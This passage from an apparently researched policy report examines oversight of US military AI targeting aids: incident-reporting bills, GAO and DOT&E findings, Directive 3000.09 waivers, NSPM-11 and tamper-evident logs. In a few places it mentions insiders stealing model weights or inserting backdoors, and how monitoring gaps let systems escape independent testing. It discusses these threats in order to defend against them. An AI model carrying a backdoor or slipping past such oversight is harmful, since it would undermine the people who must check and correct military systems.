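The House passed the bill, including the incident programme, by 219 votes to 206 on July 22, according to MeriTalk. The wording may have changed since May. A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill had failed on July 14. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on November 17 that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a compromise, and described its future as uncertain.

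Much of the delay has to do with money and Iran rather than AI. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy bill and defence spending to be settled together. But Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense* reports that the White House was still looking for ways to reach a $1.5 trillion defence budget, so the incident programme was still a proposal in early December 2026. If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again.

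### What S. 5601 would add

S. 5601, which Senators Banks and Gillibrand introduced on September 29, 2026, concerns what suppliers must tell the Pentagon. According to a summary in The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would cover companies that meet a $100 million threshold for defence AI contracts, including contracts they are still seeking. The companies must also either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years or use a model from a company that did. The latter group would include firms that build military software around another company's language model.

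Covered companies would report on staff vetting, access controls, supply chains and protection against theft or tampering. They would also report known or suspected security incidents, including espionage, sabotage and unauthorised access. They would submit all of this information with any bid and would have to recertify it at least every 90 days.

Suppliers would have to notify the department within 72 hours of anything that posed an acute national security risk. The Secretary would then have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees, so Congress might hear about a stolen model ten days after the company did. Vincent instead describes seven days as the suppliers' deadline for reporting serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model. The Office of Senator Gillibrand had listed that deadline for her earlier bill, from which this one grew. Both seven-day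 deadlines could apply, since one is for the Secretary to inform Congress and the other is for suppliers to report problems.

These rules would help against the threats that worry the sponsors. In an October letter about AI suppliers, Banks warned that a malicious employee could steal a model's parameters or insert a backdoor, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The letter included no new case of espionage at the companies with military agreements.

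Most errors in battle would not trigger a report under these rules because they involve no theft or sabotage. For example, an intact model might mislabel an ambulance, or an analyst might trust an outdated record. The supplier may not know about such errors, because the evidence is in military logs on classified networks. The armed forces would have to report them to the supplier, whereas under S. 5601 information mainly goes from the supplier to the armed forces.

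The 72-hour limit would also be far too long for targeting. A system that produces 1,000 targets a day with a 1% error rate could add about 30 more wrong targets to the list before the notice was due. A headquarters should warn other users of the same model within the hour, as its contingency plan requires, and send the full report later.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and, like the House bill, would lapse in January if Congress did not pass it.

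### Asking for an inquiry, and learning from purchases

In a September 2026 letter, Democratic senators asked defence officials to investigate errors in AI-assisted operations. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports their concern that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of effective governance, which may have led to faulty operations. The letter does not establish how many errors occurred. Democrats were then in the minority and could not compel an answer, but they will control both chambers from January. Legal 500 expects intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts.

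An inquiry would go faster if the Department of Defense already collected its own lessons, but GAO found that it did not do so systematically even for AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Department of Defense. Under White House guidance, agencies were supposed to share what they learned through a common online repository. Officials at all four agencies said they were not prepared to do so because their own policies did not require them to collect lessons.

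As a result, an office that discovers it should have demanded data rights or a particular test has no dependable way to warn the next buyer. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed. The 13 purchases were not a representative sample, and GAO studied contracts rather than failures in combat. Still, recording why a contract went badly is much easier than recording why a strike did, so a department with no routine for recording contract problems is unlikely to have a good one for strikes.

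### Should safety inquiries be separate from disciplinary ones?

People hide mistakes if reporting them could end their careers. US military aviation deals with this by running two inquiries after a serious crash. In the Air Force, a safety board looks for the cause to prevent another crash. It can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. A separate accident board gathers evidence for legal and disciplinary purposes and for the public. It receives the factual material, such as wreckage and flight data, but not the confidential statements. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold such statements from a company that requested them under freedom of information law.

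The House programme would offer less protection. It emphasises non-punitive reporting, but would protect people who report in good faith only from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone". A commander could still punish an analyst for the mistake she reported if there was other evidence of it. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* warns that contractors may find this protection weaker than they hoped and may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government.

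The Patriot losses show why investigators need candid accounts from the people involved. According to Hawley, the officer who ordered launchers to ready either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Better training would help prevent the first error and a clearer display the second, but an officer facing a reprimand has good reason not to explain which it was.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

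A pilot who hides a fault may die in the next crash, so aircrews have a strong personal interest in honest safety inquiries. A targeting staff is usually far from the people it might kill by mistake. Those people and their families are outside the organisation, and they do not benefit from a confidential finding that helps the next targeting staff.

Some targeting errors may also be crimes. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for and prosecute people responsible for the gravest violations, and a safety board's promise of confidentiality cannot remove that duty. Whether a wrongful strike was criminal can depend on what someone knew and which warnings they ignored. Witnesses would tell the safety board about both in confidence, so a broad promise could keep the best evidence from prosecutors.

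Civilian aviation has a narrower rule that would suit targeting better. Pilots who report an inadvertent violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A headquarters could likewise protect honest reports of near misses and vulnerabilities. After a strike that may have been unlawful, criminal investigators would question the witnesses first, and a safety board could promise confidentiality only if those investigators agreed.

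Waiting for a criminal inquiry can delay a safety warning by months while other units keep using the same software. Good logs would prevent much of this delay, because a safety team could use them to identify an outdated image and send a warning the same day, before anyone had given a statement. The logs would then go to both the safety and criminal inquiries, as flight data does after a crash. If they record what the analyst saw and did, the inquiries will also depend less on what the analyst is willing to say.

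However, detailed logs could make staff more defensive. Analysts who know that a prosecutor may read the logs might open every image just to appear thorough, or discuss their doubts only where they won't be recorded. To test whether protecting staff who report near misses helps, the armed forces could introduce protection in a randomly chosen half of their targeting units, then compare the number of near misses each unit reports with the number in its logs. If the protected units still report only one near miss in ten after six months, the promise of protection is not enough, perhaps because staff do not believe it.

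## Checking systems that outsiders may not see

The logs of a targeting aid will usually be on a classified network, so even a complete log is useful only to people who are allowed to read it. In the United States, each overseer of military AI can see a different part of the evidence, and the department being examined often decides how much each one sees.

| Overseer | What it may see | Through whom |
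|---|---|---|
| Operational test office (DOT&E) | Any department record its director considers necessary | The programmes and the armed services |
| Inspector general | Most records, unless the defense secretary stops the inquiry | Department staff, including those who complain |
| GAO | Classified records, with an exception for some intelligence work | The agencies it audits |
| Defence committees | Classified reports and briefings, some of them for senior members only | The defense secretary |
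| Courts | What a judge orders the government to produce, unless a secrecy claim succeeds | The parties to a case |
| AI supplier | What its contract allows | Its cleared employees, or the customer |
| The public | Unclassified reports and leaks | The overseers above, and journalists |

### The internal tester

DOT&E has the widest legal access of any overseer, but it needs cleared staff and secure rooms to use that access. Both have been scarcer since May 27, 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of good weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

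Accounts of the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing office range from about half to about three-quarters because they use different staff counts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a starting total of 94 people, so a reduction to 45 was a 52% cut. GAO compared authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30, a 76% cut.

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, after several years between 237 and 266, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes had finished testing or merged with others, the military had cancelled some, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. One of those it dropped was the Army's new M7 rifle. In *Army’s newest rifle for soldiers dropped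 from independent testing program*, a defence official told Task & Purpose that the office's staff had already observed extensive trials of the rifle and reported on them. The shorter list therefore does not prove that weapons went untested. But once a programme leaves the list, the military service running it can decide to start full production.

Even with fewer programmes, the number per authorised civilian post rose from about two to almost six. Two Democratic members of Congress quoted GAO's findings on the effects in a letter to Hegseth, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August. Staff took on programmes in fields they did not know. For about two months they could not use the central collection of test data, because a contractor managed it and Hegseth had ended contractor support. They also had less access to the secure rooms for reading the most sensitive material.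 The members added that by May 2026 the department had given no analysis to justify the cut.

The law also does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee classified programmes or those on a faster purchasing route for prototypes, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the faster route. A small classified AI programme could therefore avoid independent testing without breaking an explicit rule.

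Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the two directors who ran the office before the cut, criticised the cut publicly in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. They accept that automated tools can take over some of the work, but object to removing the testers before those tools are reliable, which could leave the armed forces with neither. They also argue that cutting tests may slow the adoption of AI, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they do not know. Former directors might be expected to defend their office, but the department could check the claim about adoption by comparing how often units use well-tested and barely tested systems.

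Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in a November 2025 speech. His position is coherent if late weapons lead to more deaths than faulty ones, but the department needs test results to find out whether they do. GAO reported a higher risk that faulty weapons will reach troops but did not confirm a case in which one had. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, since an office with fewer testers will also find fewer faults. GAO's figures cover weapons of every kind, so they do not show how much AI testing the department has lost.

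### The inspector general

The Department of Defense's inspector general investigates waste and misconduct from inside the department, with cleared staff and a right to see most records. An analyst who thinks commanders are ignoring a targeting aid's errors can lawfully take a classified complaint to the inspector general.

The defense secretary may stop an inspector general's inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he judges that national security requires it. An inquiry into a targeting system would probably need both. The inspector general must then notify congressional committees within 30 days, which makes the secretary's decision hard to hide.

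DoD OIG has examined military AI before. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* assessed how CDAO governs and buys AI, and a redacted version is public. The report lists one of its two recommendations as "closed" and the other as "resolved". The inspector general closes a recommendation only after verifying the correction, whereas "resolved" can mean just that managers have agreed to make one. For a reader who cannot see the classified evidence, "closed" is therefore a much stronger sign that the problem was fixed.

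### GAO and its October 2026 review

GAO's auditors can hold clearances, and the law requires agencies to give them records. GAO can sue an agency that refuses, but not over activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. That exception could matter for targeting aids, which depend on intelligence data.

Lawsuits are slow, so GAO mostly needs agencies to cooperate. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) describes an 18-month audit of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage at all, which left GAO unsure whether the public's data had been safe. None of the six was a military agency. The Pentagon's classified networks and restricted programmes would give it even more ways to delay an auditor.

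#### What GAO found

The Pentagon did cooperate with GAO's review of "Responsible AI", the department's effort to speed up the adoption of AI by making it safe and trustworthy. A 2022 plan divided this effort into 64 tasks, and 29 of them were still incomplete in April 2026, Military Times reported. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. A council meant to help parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four of those parts told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period.

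GAO also surveyed ten officials, each about one AI project in a different part of the department. It chose the ten projects from more than 300, including ones for recognising targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
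| Has the team identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do the project's requirements match the department's Responsible AI principles? | Four said they did not |

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the survey ran from June to August 2025 and that nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or were doing so. The principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo has less force than a formal department instruction and that some projects were at an early stage.

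#### What a survey of officials can establish

The survey records what ten officials knew and were willing to tell an auditor, so it does not show whether their systems work. An official who answered "yes" on monitoring could have meant that staff check outputs every day, or only that an unfunded plan mentions monitoring.

The unfavourable answers are more informative, since officials have little reason to make their own projects look bad. If the person chosen to speak for a project does not know whether anyone will monitor it, the monitoring plan is probably incomplete or has not reached the people who must carry it out. That is tolerable in an early prototype but alarming in a system about to enter service. The four teams that had identified no operational risks are also a concern. They had probably not finished looking for risks, since a proper hazard analysis of almost any military system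 would find some.

GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Even if it had drawn them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share from 7% to 65%. The count of unfinished tasks is stronger evidence because it comes from CDAO's own records and covers the entire plan, but it gives trivial and important tasks the same weight.

A future review could learn much more from the same ten projects by asking for documents. An official who answers "yes" when asked about monitoring should be able to name the person who does it and produce last month's error count and a record of what happened after the last alarm. Auditors with security clearance could check all three and publish only the number of projects that had them.

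The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had done neither by October 22, according to KJZZ. GAO's list of projects may also be incomplete, and auditors would be unable to sample any project missing from it. Officials told GAO that the real number of AI uses was probably higher than the 378 reported. In 2022, GAO found that the department's AI inventory excluded classified activities, according to HS Today's *GAO Tells DOD to Improve AI Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance*.

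### Congressional committees

Members of Congress are entitled to classified information by virtue of their office, but their staff need security clearances. For the most restricted programmes, the defence secretary may limit reports to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Those lawmakers may then have nobody with technical training to help them, which makes it hard to question a briefing on a model's error rate.

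Congressional committees depend on others for most of their evidence. They learn what to ask about from testers and auditors, so a cut to DOT&E also weakens congressional oversight. In their August letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked 26 questions and requested answers within two weeks. As members of the minority, the two cannot force a reply, but a committee majority can issue a subpoena or withhold money.

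### Courts

Federal judges can read classified evidence without a clearance, but the government can ask them to exclude it. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the 1948 crash in Georgia of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report, which the Air Force refused to release. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. In 2000, the daughter of one of the engineers found a declassified copy. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment.

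The case shows how a secrecy claim can protect a document that is embarrassing as well as one that is dangerous to release. A judge could reduce the risk of misuse by reading the document in private before ruling, but the court in *Reynolds* declined to require this.

Families of people killed by a military AI system, such as a targeting aid, could also have their lawsuits dismissed before anyone had to produce a log. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because they arose from combat.

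Courts are more useful for disputes that do not depend on what happened in battle, such as whether the department must release a report under freedom of information law. In criminal cases, judges can approve unclassified summaries in place of secret documents. Courts hear only the cases that somebody brings, usually long after the event.

### The supplier

A company usually learns how its model fails by studying how customers use it. On a classified network, it may see none of this use unless it has cleared employees there or the customer sends information back. As a result, the company doesn't know how the model performs in a headquarters, and the military doesn't know how the company trained it.

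The military has not made up for this with its own tests, so it depends on assurances from suppliers who cannot observe the setting where their models are used. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon relies on suppliers' benchmarks, and no office in the department can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs. The essay reports that CDAO's Responsible AI staff had begun to build clearer test procedures in spring 2026 but then lost people to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. Getting security clearance for a replacement engineer takes most of a year.

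Secrecy also makes a supplier's limits on use hard to enforce. A contract might forbid the customer from letting a company's model select targets without human approval, but the company could not check compliance without seeing some record of approvals. The administration has moved towards removing such limits. GAO notes that the January 2026 AI strategy calls for models free of usage restrictions that might prevent lawful military applications. That leaves the department to judge its own conduct, which increases the need for an independent check.

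The two sides could share a little information at low risk. A headquarters that already checks 200 outputs a day could send the supplier a monthly report of the model version, the number of outputs checked and the number that were wrong. If the errors rose from 120 to 240 per 6,000 outputs after an update, the supplier would know that something had changed without learning anything about the targets. It would still need an employee with a security clearance to find out why the errors had increased.

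### The public

For 25 years, anyone could read DOT&E's unclassified annual reports on how weapons had performed in tests. On July 30, 2026, its director, Amy Henninger, restricted them to people with a military access card. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Other officials had earlier stopped GAO from publishing its annual report on the F-35 fighter by labelling it "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

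The department's reason is a serious one, because AI has made it much easier to search thousands of pages for a pattern. But it is a weak reason for withdrawing old reports, since foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to copy them and the watchdog group POGO (2026) has put an archive of them online. It is a stronger reason for withholding future reports, which could describe weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet.

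The law leaves less room for withholding DOT&E's annual reports to Congress. If a report is classified or controlled, the director must also submit a version that is neither. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that the law also requires the office to publish the reports online. The next report is due in early 2027, so it is not yet clear whether the department will comply.

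The public also lacks a basic list of military AI. Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the 11 agencies that GAO examined reported 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. The Department of Defense is exempt from publishing an inventory. Disclosing some of its uses would help an enemy, but disclosing many others, such as software that drafts purchasing documents, probably would not.

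### The nuclear fail-safe reviews

The United States has twice arranged for outsiders to examine systems more secret than any targeting aid. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee to look for ways that someone might launch a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired it. The committee reported in 1992 and is often credited with getting the Navy to add a coded control to its missile submarines, which it had done by 1997. Until then, crews had been physically able to launch without a code from outside.

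In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered a new independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, the command and communications systems that control them, and the sensors that warn of an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, had argued that such a review was overdue because cyberattacks had become a much greater threat since the 1990s. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review confirmed that the work had been commissioned. It is hard to tell from public documents who carried it out, and no public summary of the findings appears to exist.

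The older review is the better precedent because it seems to have led to a specific repair that outsiders can identify. The newer review shows that Congress can order an outside examination of the most sensitive systems, but the public cannot tell whether it was thorough or whether anyone acted on it.

Military AI would need more frequent reviews than nuclear weapons have had. About 30 years passed between the two nuclear reviews, but suppliers may replace a language model several times a year. A law ordering a fail-safe review of targeting systems should therefore set dates for both the first review and the next. It should also specify who appoints the reviewers, which systems they may access and when an unclassified summary is due.

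### Four ways to check a secret system

#### Cleared outside panels

A panel of perhaps eight outsiders with security clearances could examine a targeting aid's logs, test results and hazard list, following the audit steps described earlier. The panel could include specialists the department does not employ and compare programmes whose staff are not allowed to know about each other's work.

The department would grant the clearances, so it could refuse one to an awkward candidate or delay it until the panel's term had almost ended. Many qualified people also work for military suppliers. Congress could reduce both problems by choosing half the members, setting a deadline for clearance decisions and publishing the members' commercial interests. A harder problem is that the panel could not ask to examine a programme it had never heard of. Someone outside the panel, such as the inspector general,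 would need to certify in writing that the panel's list of programmes was complete.

#### Public summaries with secret annexes

A report can put sensitive details in a classified annex and publish the rest. But the department decides what goes in the annex, so officials who want to avoid embarrassment can put every significant finding there.

Congress could prevent much of this by specifying in advance what the summary must contain. For a targeting aid, the summary might have to include the number of trials, the failure limit, who set the limit, whether the system met it and how many serious hazards remained open. An enemy would learn little from "1,200 trials, limit not met, three serious hazards open". A detail such as "fails in fog" would help an enemy, so it belongs in the annex. Readers could also compare the five facts from year to year, and would notice if a department stopped reporting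 one.

#### Tamper-evident logs, opened later

A headquarters can prove years later that nobody has altered its logs, without publishing them now. The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any record into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to construct another record with the same one. The software calculates each new fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint together:

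hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here rₙ is the nth record, H is the hash function and hₙ is the resulting fingerprint. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, altering an old record changes every later fingerprint.

The headquarters would publish the latest fingerprint once a day. A common hash function produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. It reveals nothing useful about the records as long as the software adds a secret random number to each record, which prevents anyone from testing guesses about the contents. When an inspector gets access, she recalculates the chain and compares it with the published values. If the headquarters that planned the Minab strike had done this, a later Congress could check that that day's logs were the originals.

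The method detects only changes made after publication, so staff could still falsify a record before that day's publication. Publishing every hour would leave them less time. The method also cannot show that the software recorded everything, or that an entry was true when somebody typed it. Numbering the strikes in a separate system would help expose missing entries. The log is useful only if somebody reads it, so the rules should give a named inspector access after a fixed period, perhaps two years. Automatic declassification would come too late to correct a system still in use, because US secrets normally become eligible for it only after 25 years, with many exceptions.

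#### Tests on unclassified stand-ins

The department could also build a public copy of a system, with the secrets left out. A stand-in for a targeting aid might use the same commercial language model and screens as the original, but with purchased satellite images and invented target records. University researchers could then look for faults without needing clearances, and far more of them could take part than could serve on any panel.

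A fault in the stand-in is good evidence of a fault in the real system if both share the part that failed. For example, if researchers found that the stand-in's screen displayed a ten-year-old record as current, the military could quickly check its own screen for the same fault. Finding no faults in the stand-in is much weaker evidence that the real system has none, because the secret version has different data, extra software and perhaps further training. The difference between the copy that outsiders tested and the system that soldiers use is another case of distribution shift.

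Cleared testers can measure how well the copy represents the original by running the same cases on both, much as they would check a simulator against live trials. They could publish how many results matched without revealing the cases. They would have to repeat the comparison whenever the military changed its version, and the department might be tempted to maintain the public copy better than the one in service.

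## Making the requirements binding

A US military programme that skips its audit or never rehearses its response to a breakdown usually breaks no law, because most rules for military AI are the Department of Defense's own policies, which its officials can waive. How firmly a rule binds depends on who can waive it, whether anyone else learns of the waiver, and what happens to people who ignore the rule.

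### From a memo to a court order

This table ranks six means of compulsion, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Means | Example | Who can set it aside | What happens if officials ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | The 2021 principles for Responsible AI | Whoever signed it, or a successor, with another memo | Usually nothing |
| Directive or instruction | Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The official it names, such as the deputy secretary | A superior may object |
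| Contract term | A right to inspect training data | Both parties by agreement, and the government can usually end the contract | The other party can claim money |
| Statute | The law that gives DOT&E access to records | Congress, or an official to whom the law gives a waiver | Hearings, a critical GAO report, sometimes a lawsuit |
| Withheld funds | Money that stays locked until a report arrives | Congress | Officials who knowingly spend it can face criminal penalties |
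| Court order | An order to release a document | The judge or a higher court | Contempt of court |

How a requirement is drafted matters as much as the type of legal instrument that contains it. A statute without a deadline may change less than a well-written contract. A president's memorandum outranks the department's directives, but the next president can cancel it. A judge can issue an order only after someone with a right to sue has sued.

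Congress can enforce a requirement without a lawsuit by withholding money. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, it held back a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until he handed over, among other things, unedited video of US strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. It could likewise withhold a targeting programme's funding until it receives an audit report.

Officials can also strengthen a policy by turning it into a contract term. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. Companies whose AI helps write the Pentagon's own software must guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or use it to train outside models. They must also let designated authorities audit and monitor the use of their services. The instruction covers programming tools, but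 the same audit clause in a contract for a targeting system would give auditors the access that suppliers often refuse.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before units receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

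Whether a weapon needs the review depends on how the department intends to use it. These examples apply the directive's categories.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a ship an operator has selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | No |
| A supervised system that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No |
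| A jammer that disables drones without physical force | No |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes |
| The same drone, already approved, with software that also attacks trucks | Yes, again |

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those that aim at objects, not people. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is harder to apply. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its operator selects a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a "specific target group", but not if the operator selects only a model of tank. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Under this directive, which programmes face a review depends on how that disagreement is resolved.

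The Department of Defense requires its acquisition rules to make programmes document any decision that a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. An inspector could collect those documents and check whether the reasons still hold. That would probably be the quickest way to find a weapon that no longer qualifies for its exemption.

In the first review, the three officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the programme has a test plan. In the second, they check that the weapon has undergone realistic testing and legal review, and that somebody will monitor its surroundings, data and use for changes. The directive assigns the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it contains no threshold.

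A working group that includes lawyers, CDAO and DOT&E advises the reviewers. Only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces may belong to it, so outside auditors have no role in the process. DOT&E, which is likely to know most about how the weapon performed in tests, does not vote on approval.

#### The urgent-need waiver

Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase, set an expiry date for a waiver, or require anyone to carry out the missed review later.

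The waiver covers only the approvals and the checks that go with them. The directive separately requires testing and a legal review, and those requirements still apply. However, no senior official has to look at the test results before units receive the weapon.

A better waiver would name the missing evidence and expire automatically after perhaps 180 days unless the reviewers had met by then. Congress has dealt with part of the problem. The fiscal 2025 defence act ordered annual reports to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers under the directive. The committees should therefore know more than the public about how often the department uses waivers.

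#### Has any weapon gone through it?

The directive was first issued in 2012. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or any that did had received a waiver. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the review.

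The US military had nonetheless used autonomous weapons "for decades", according to Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Her examples were Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns, which defend ships and bases and so probably fall under the exemptions. An empty record could therefore mean that the rule worked as its drafters intended, or that it applied to almost nothing.

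The public has no good way to tell which. After the 2023 revision, officials declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons, although one said in August 2023 that the process had begun and the details were classified. The 2019 statement is more than seven years old and predates most of the drones that would need a review. Officials could answer the question without naming any weapons by publishing a yearly count of those reviewed, approved, rejected and waived.

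### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and orders several documents that could change how they check their AI systems.

| Document | Who had to produce it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| A revised Directive 3000.09, with a review every year | Secretary of Defense | September 3 |
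| A policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | September 3 |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Secretary of Defense, through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence | October 3 |
| A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | The same officials | October 3 |

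As of early December, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. The department may have revised it without publicity, but the fiscal 2024 defence act requires it to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so lawmakers should know. Michael Horowitz, who used to run the office that receives requests for the senior review, considered an update sensible given how fast the technology changes, but said everything depends on its substance. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency.

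The testing methods may also remain unpublished. Two White House officials will review them, and the agencies will then publish them only "where appropriate". A method for comparing two models on the same images gives an enemy little help, so the department could publish the methods and keep the results secret.

#### The assurance clause

The memorandum requires the agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness is demanding, because a system must maintain its performance outside its intended conditions. But the memorandum sets no failure rate for any of the four properties, so a programme could satisfy it with almost any test result.

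The agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could not then switch off a targeting aid during a campaign, or replace the version that testers had approved with one they had never seen.

The rule could also delay an urgent repair. Suppose a company discovers a backdoor in a model that several headquarters are using. The company would have to persuade an official to approve the fix while the flawed version kept running. The contract should therefore name someone who can approve emergency changes at any hour and set a deadline for that person's answer.

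The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, which would cover most of a contingency plan. But its public text never uses the term again, so the definition doesn't require any agency to prepare such a response. A classified annex, also due by September 3, might require one. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

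#### What it repealed

Memorandum 11 cancelled President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its accompanying guidance. A framework in that guidance required someone who had not directly helped to develop a high-impact AI system to review it before an agency used it. The reviewer could work for the same agency, so the review was weaker than an independent audit, but Memorandum 11 contains no direct replacement for it.

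The review could return through the new governance policy. The White House wants that policy to match, as far as is appropriate, the guidance for civilian agencies, which calls for an independent review of high-impact AI. But an official who wanted to drop the review could argue that it was not "appropriate" for military systems.

Opinions of the memorandum differ mainly over trust. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the policy and approves of making commanders answerable for how they use AI, but he doubts whether this administration will respect the checks such a system needs. The text cannot settle that doubt, because it relies on the chain of command to police itself.

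The memorandum is much stricter with suppliers. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Exceptions may last at most a year, and the head of the agency must report each one to the White House in writing within 30 days. The directive places neither of these requirements on waivers of the weapons review, although a faulty autonomous weapon could do more harm than a contract with an uncooperative company.

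### The case for speed

The memorandum followed a faster timetable that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set on January 9. His AI strategy calls for the department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

Taken literally, that authority covers almost everything that earlier sections recommend, including test manuals, hazard ratings and security approvals. Officials who want to keep the board from waiving a requirement therefore need Congress to put it in law. If the board published how many requirements it waived, and for which kinds of system, the committees could at least see what was being lost.

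Thirty days leaves time for some useful testing. If analysts check 200 of a new model's outputs a day while nobody acts on them, they will have checked 3,000 after 15 days. If they find no dangerous errors and the outputs are independent, the rate of such errors is probably below 0.1%. That leaves about two weeks for a security check and trials with users, which is very little time. The 30-day rule does most harm if officials think they must put the model into use by day 30 whatever the test results, so the department should pause the 30-day period when a model fails a test.

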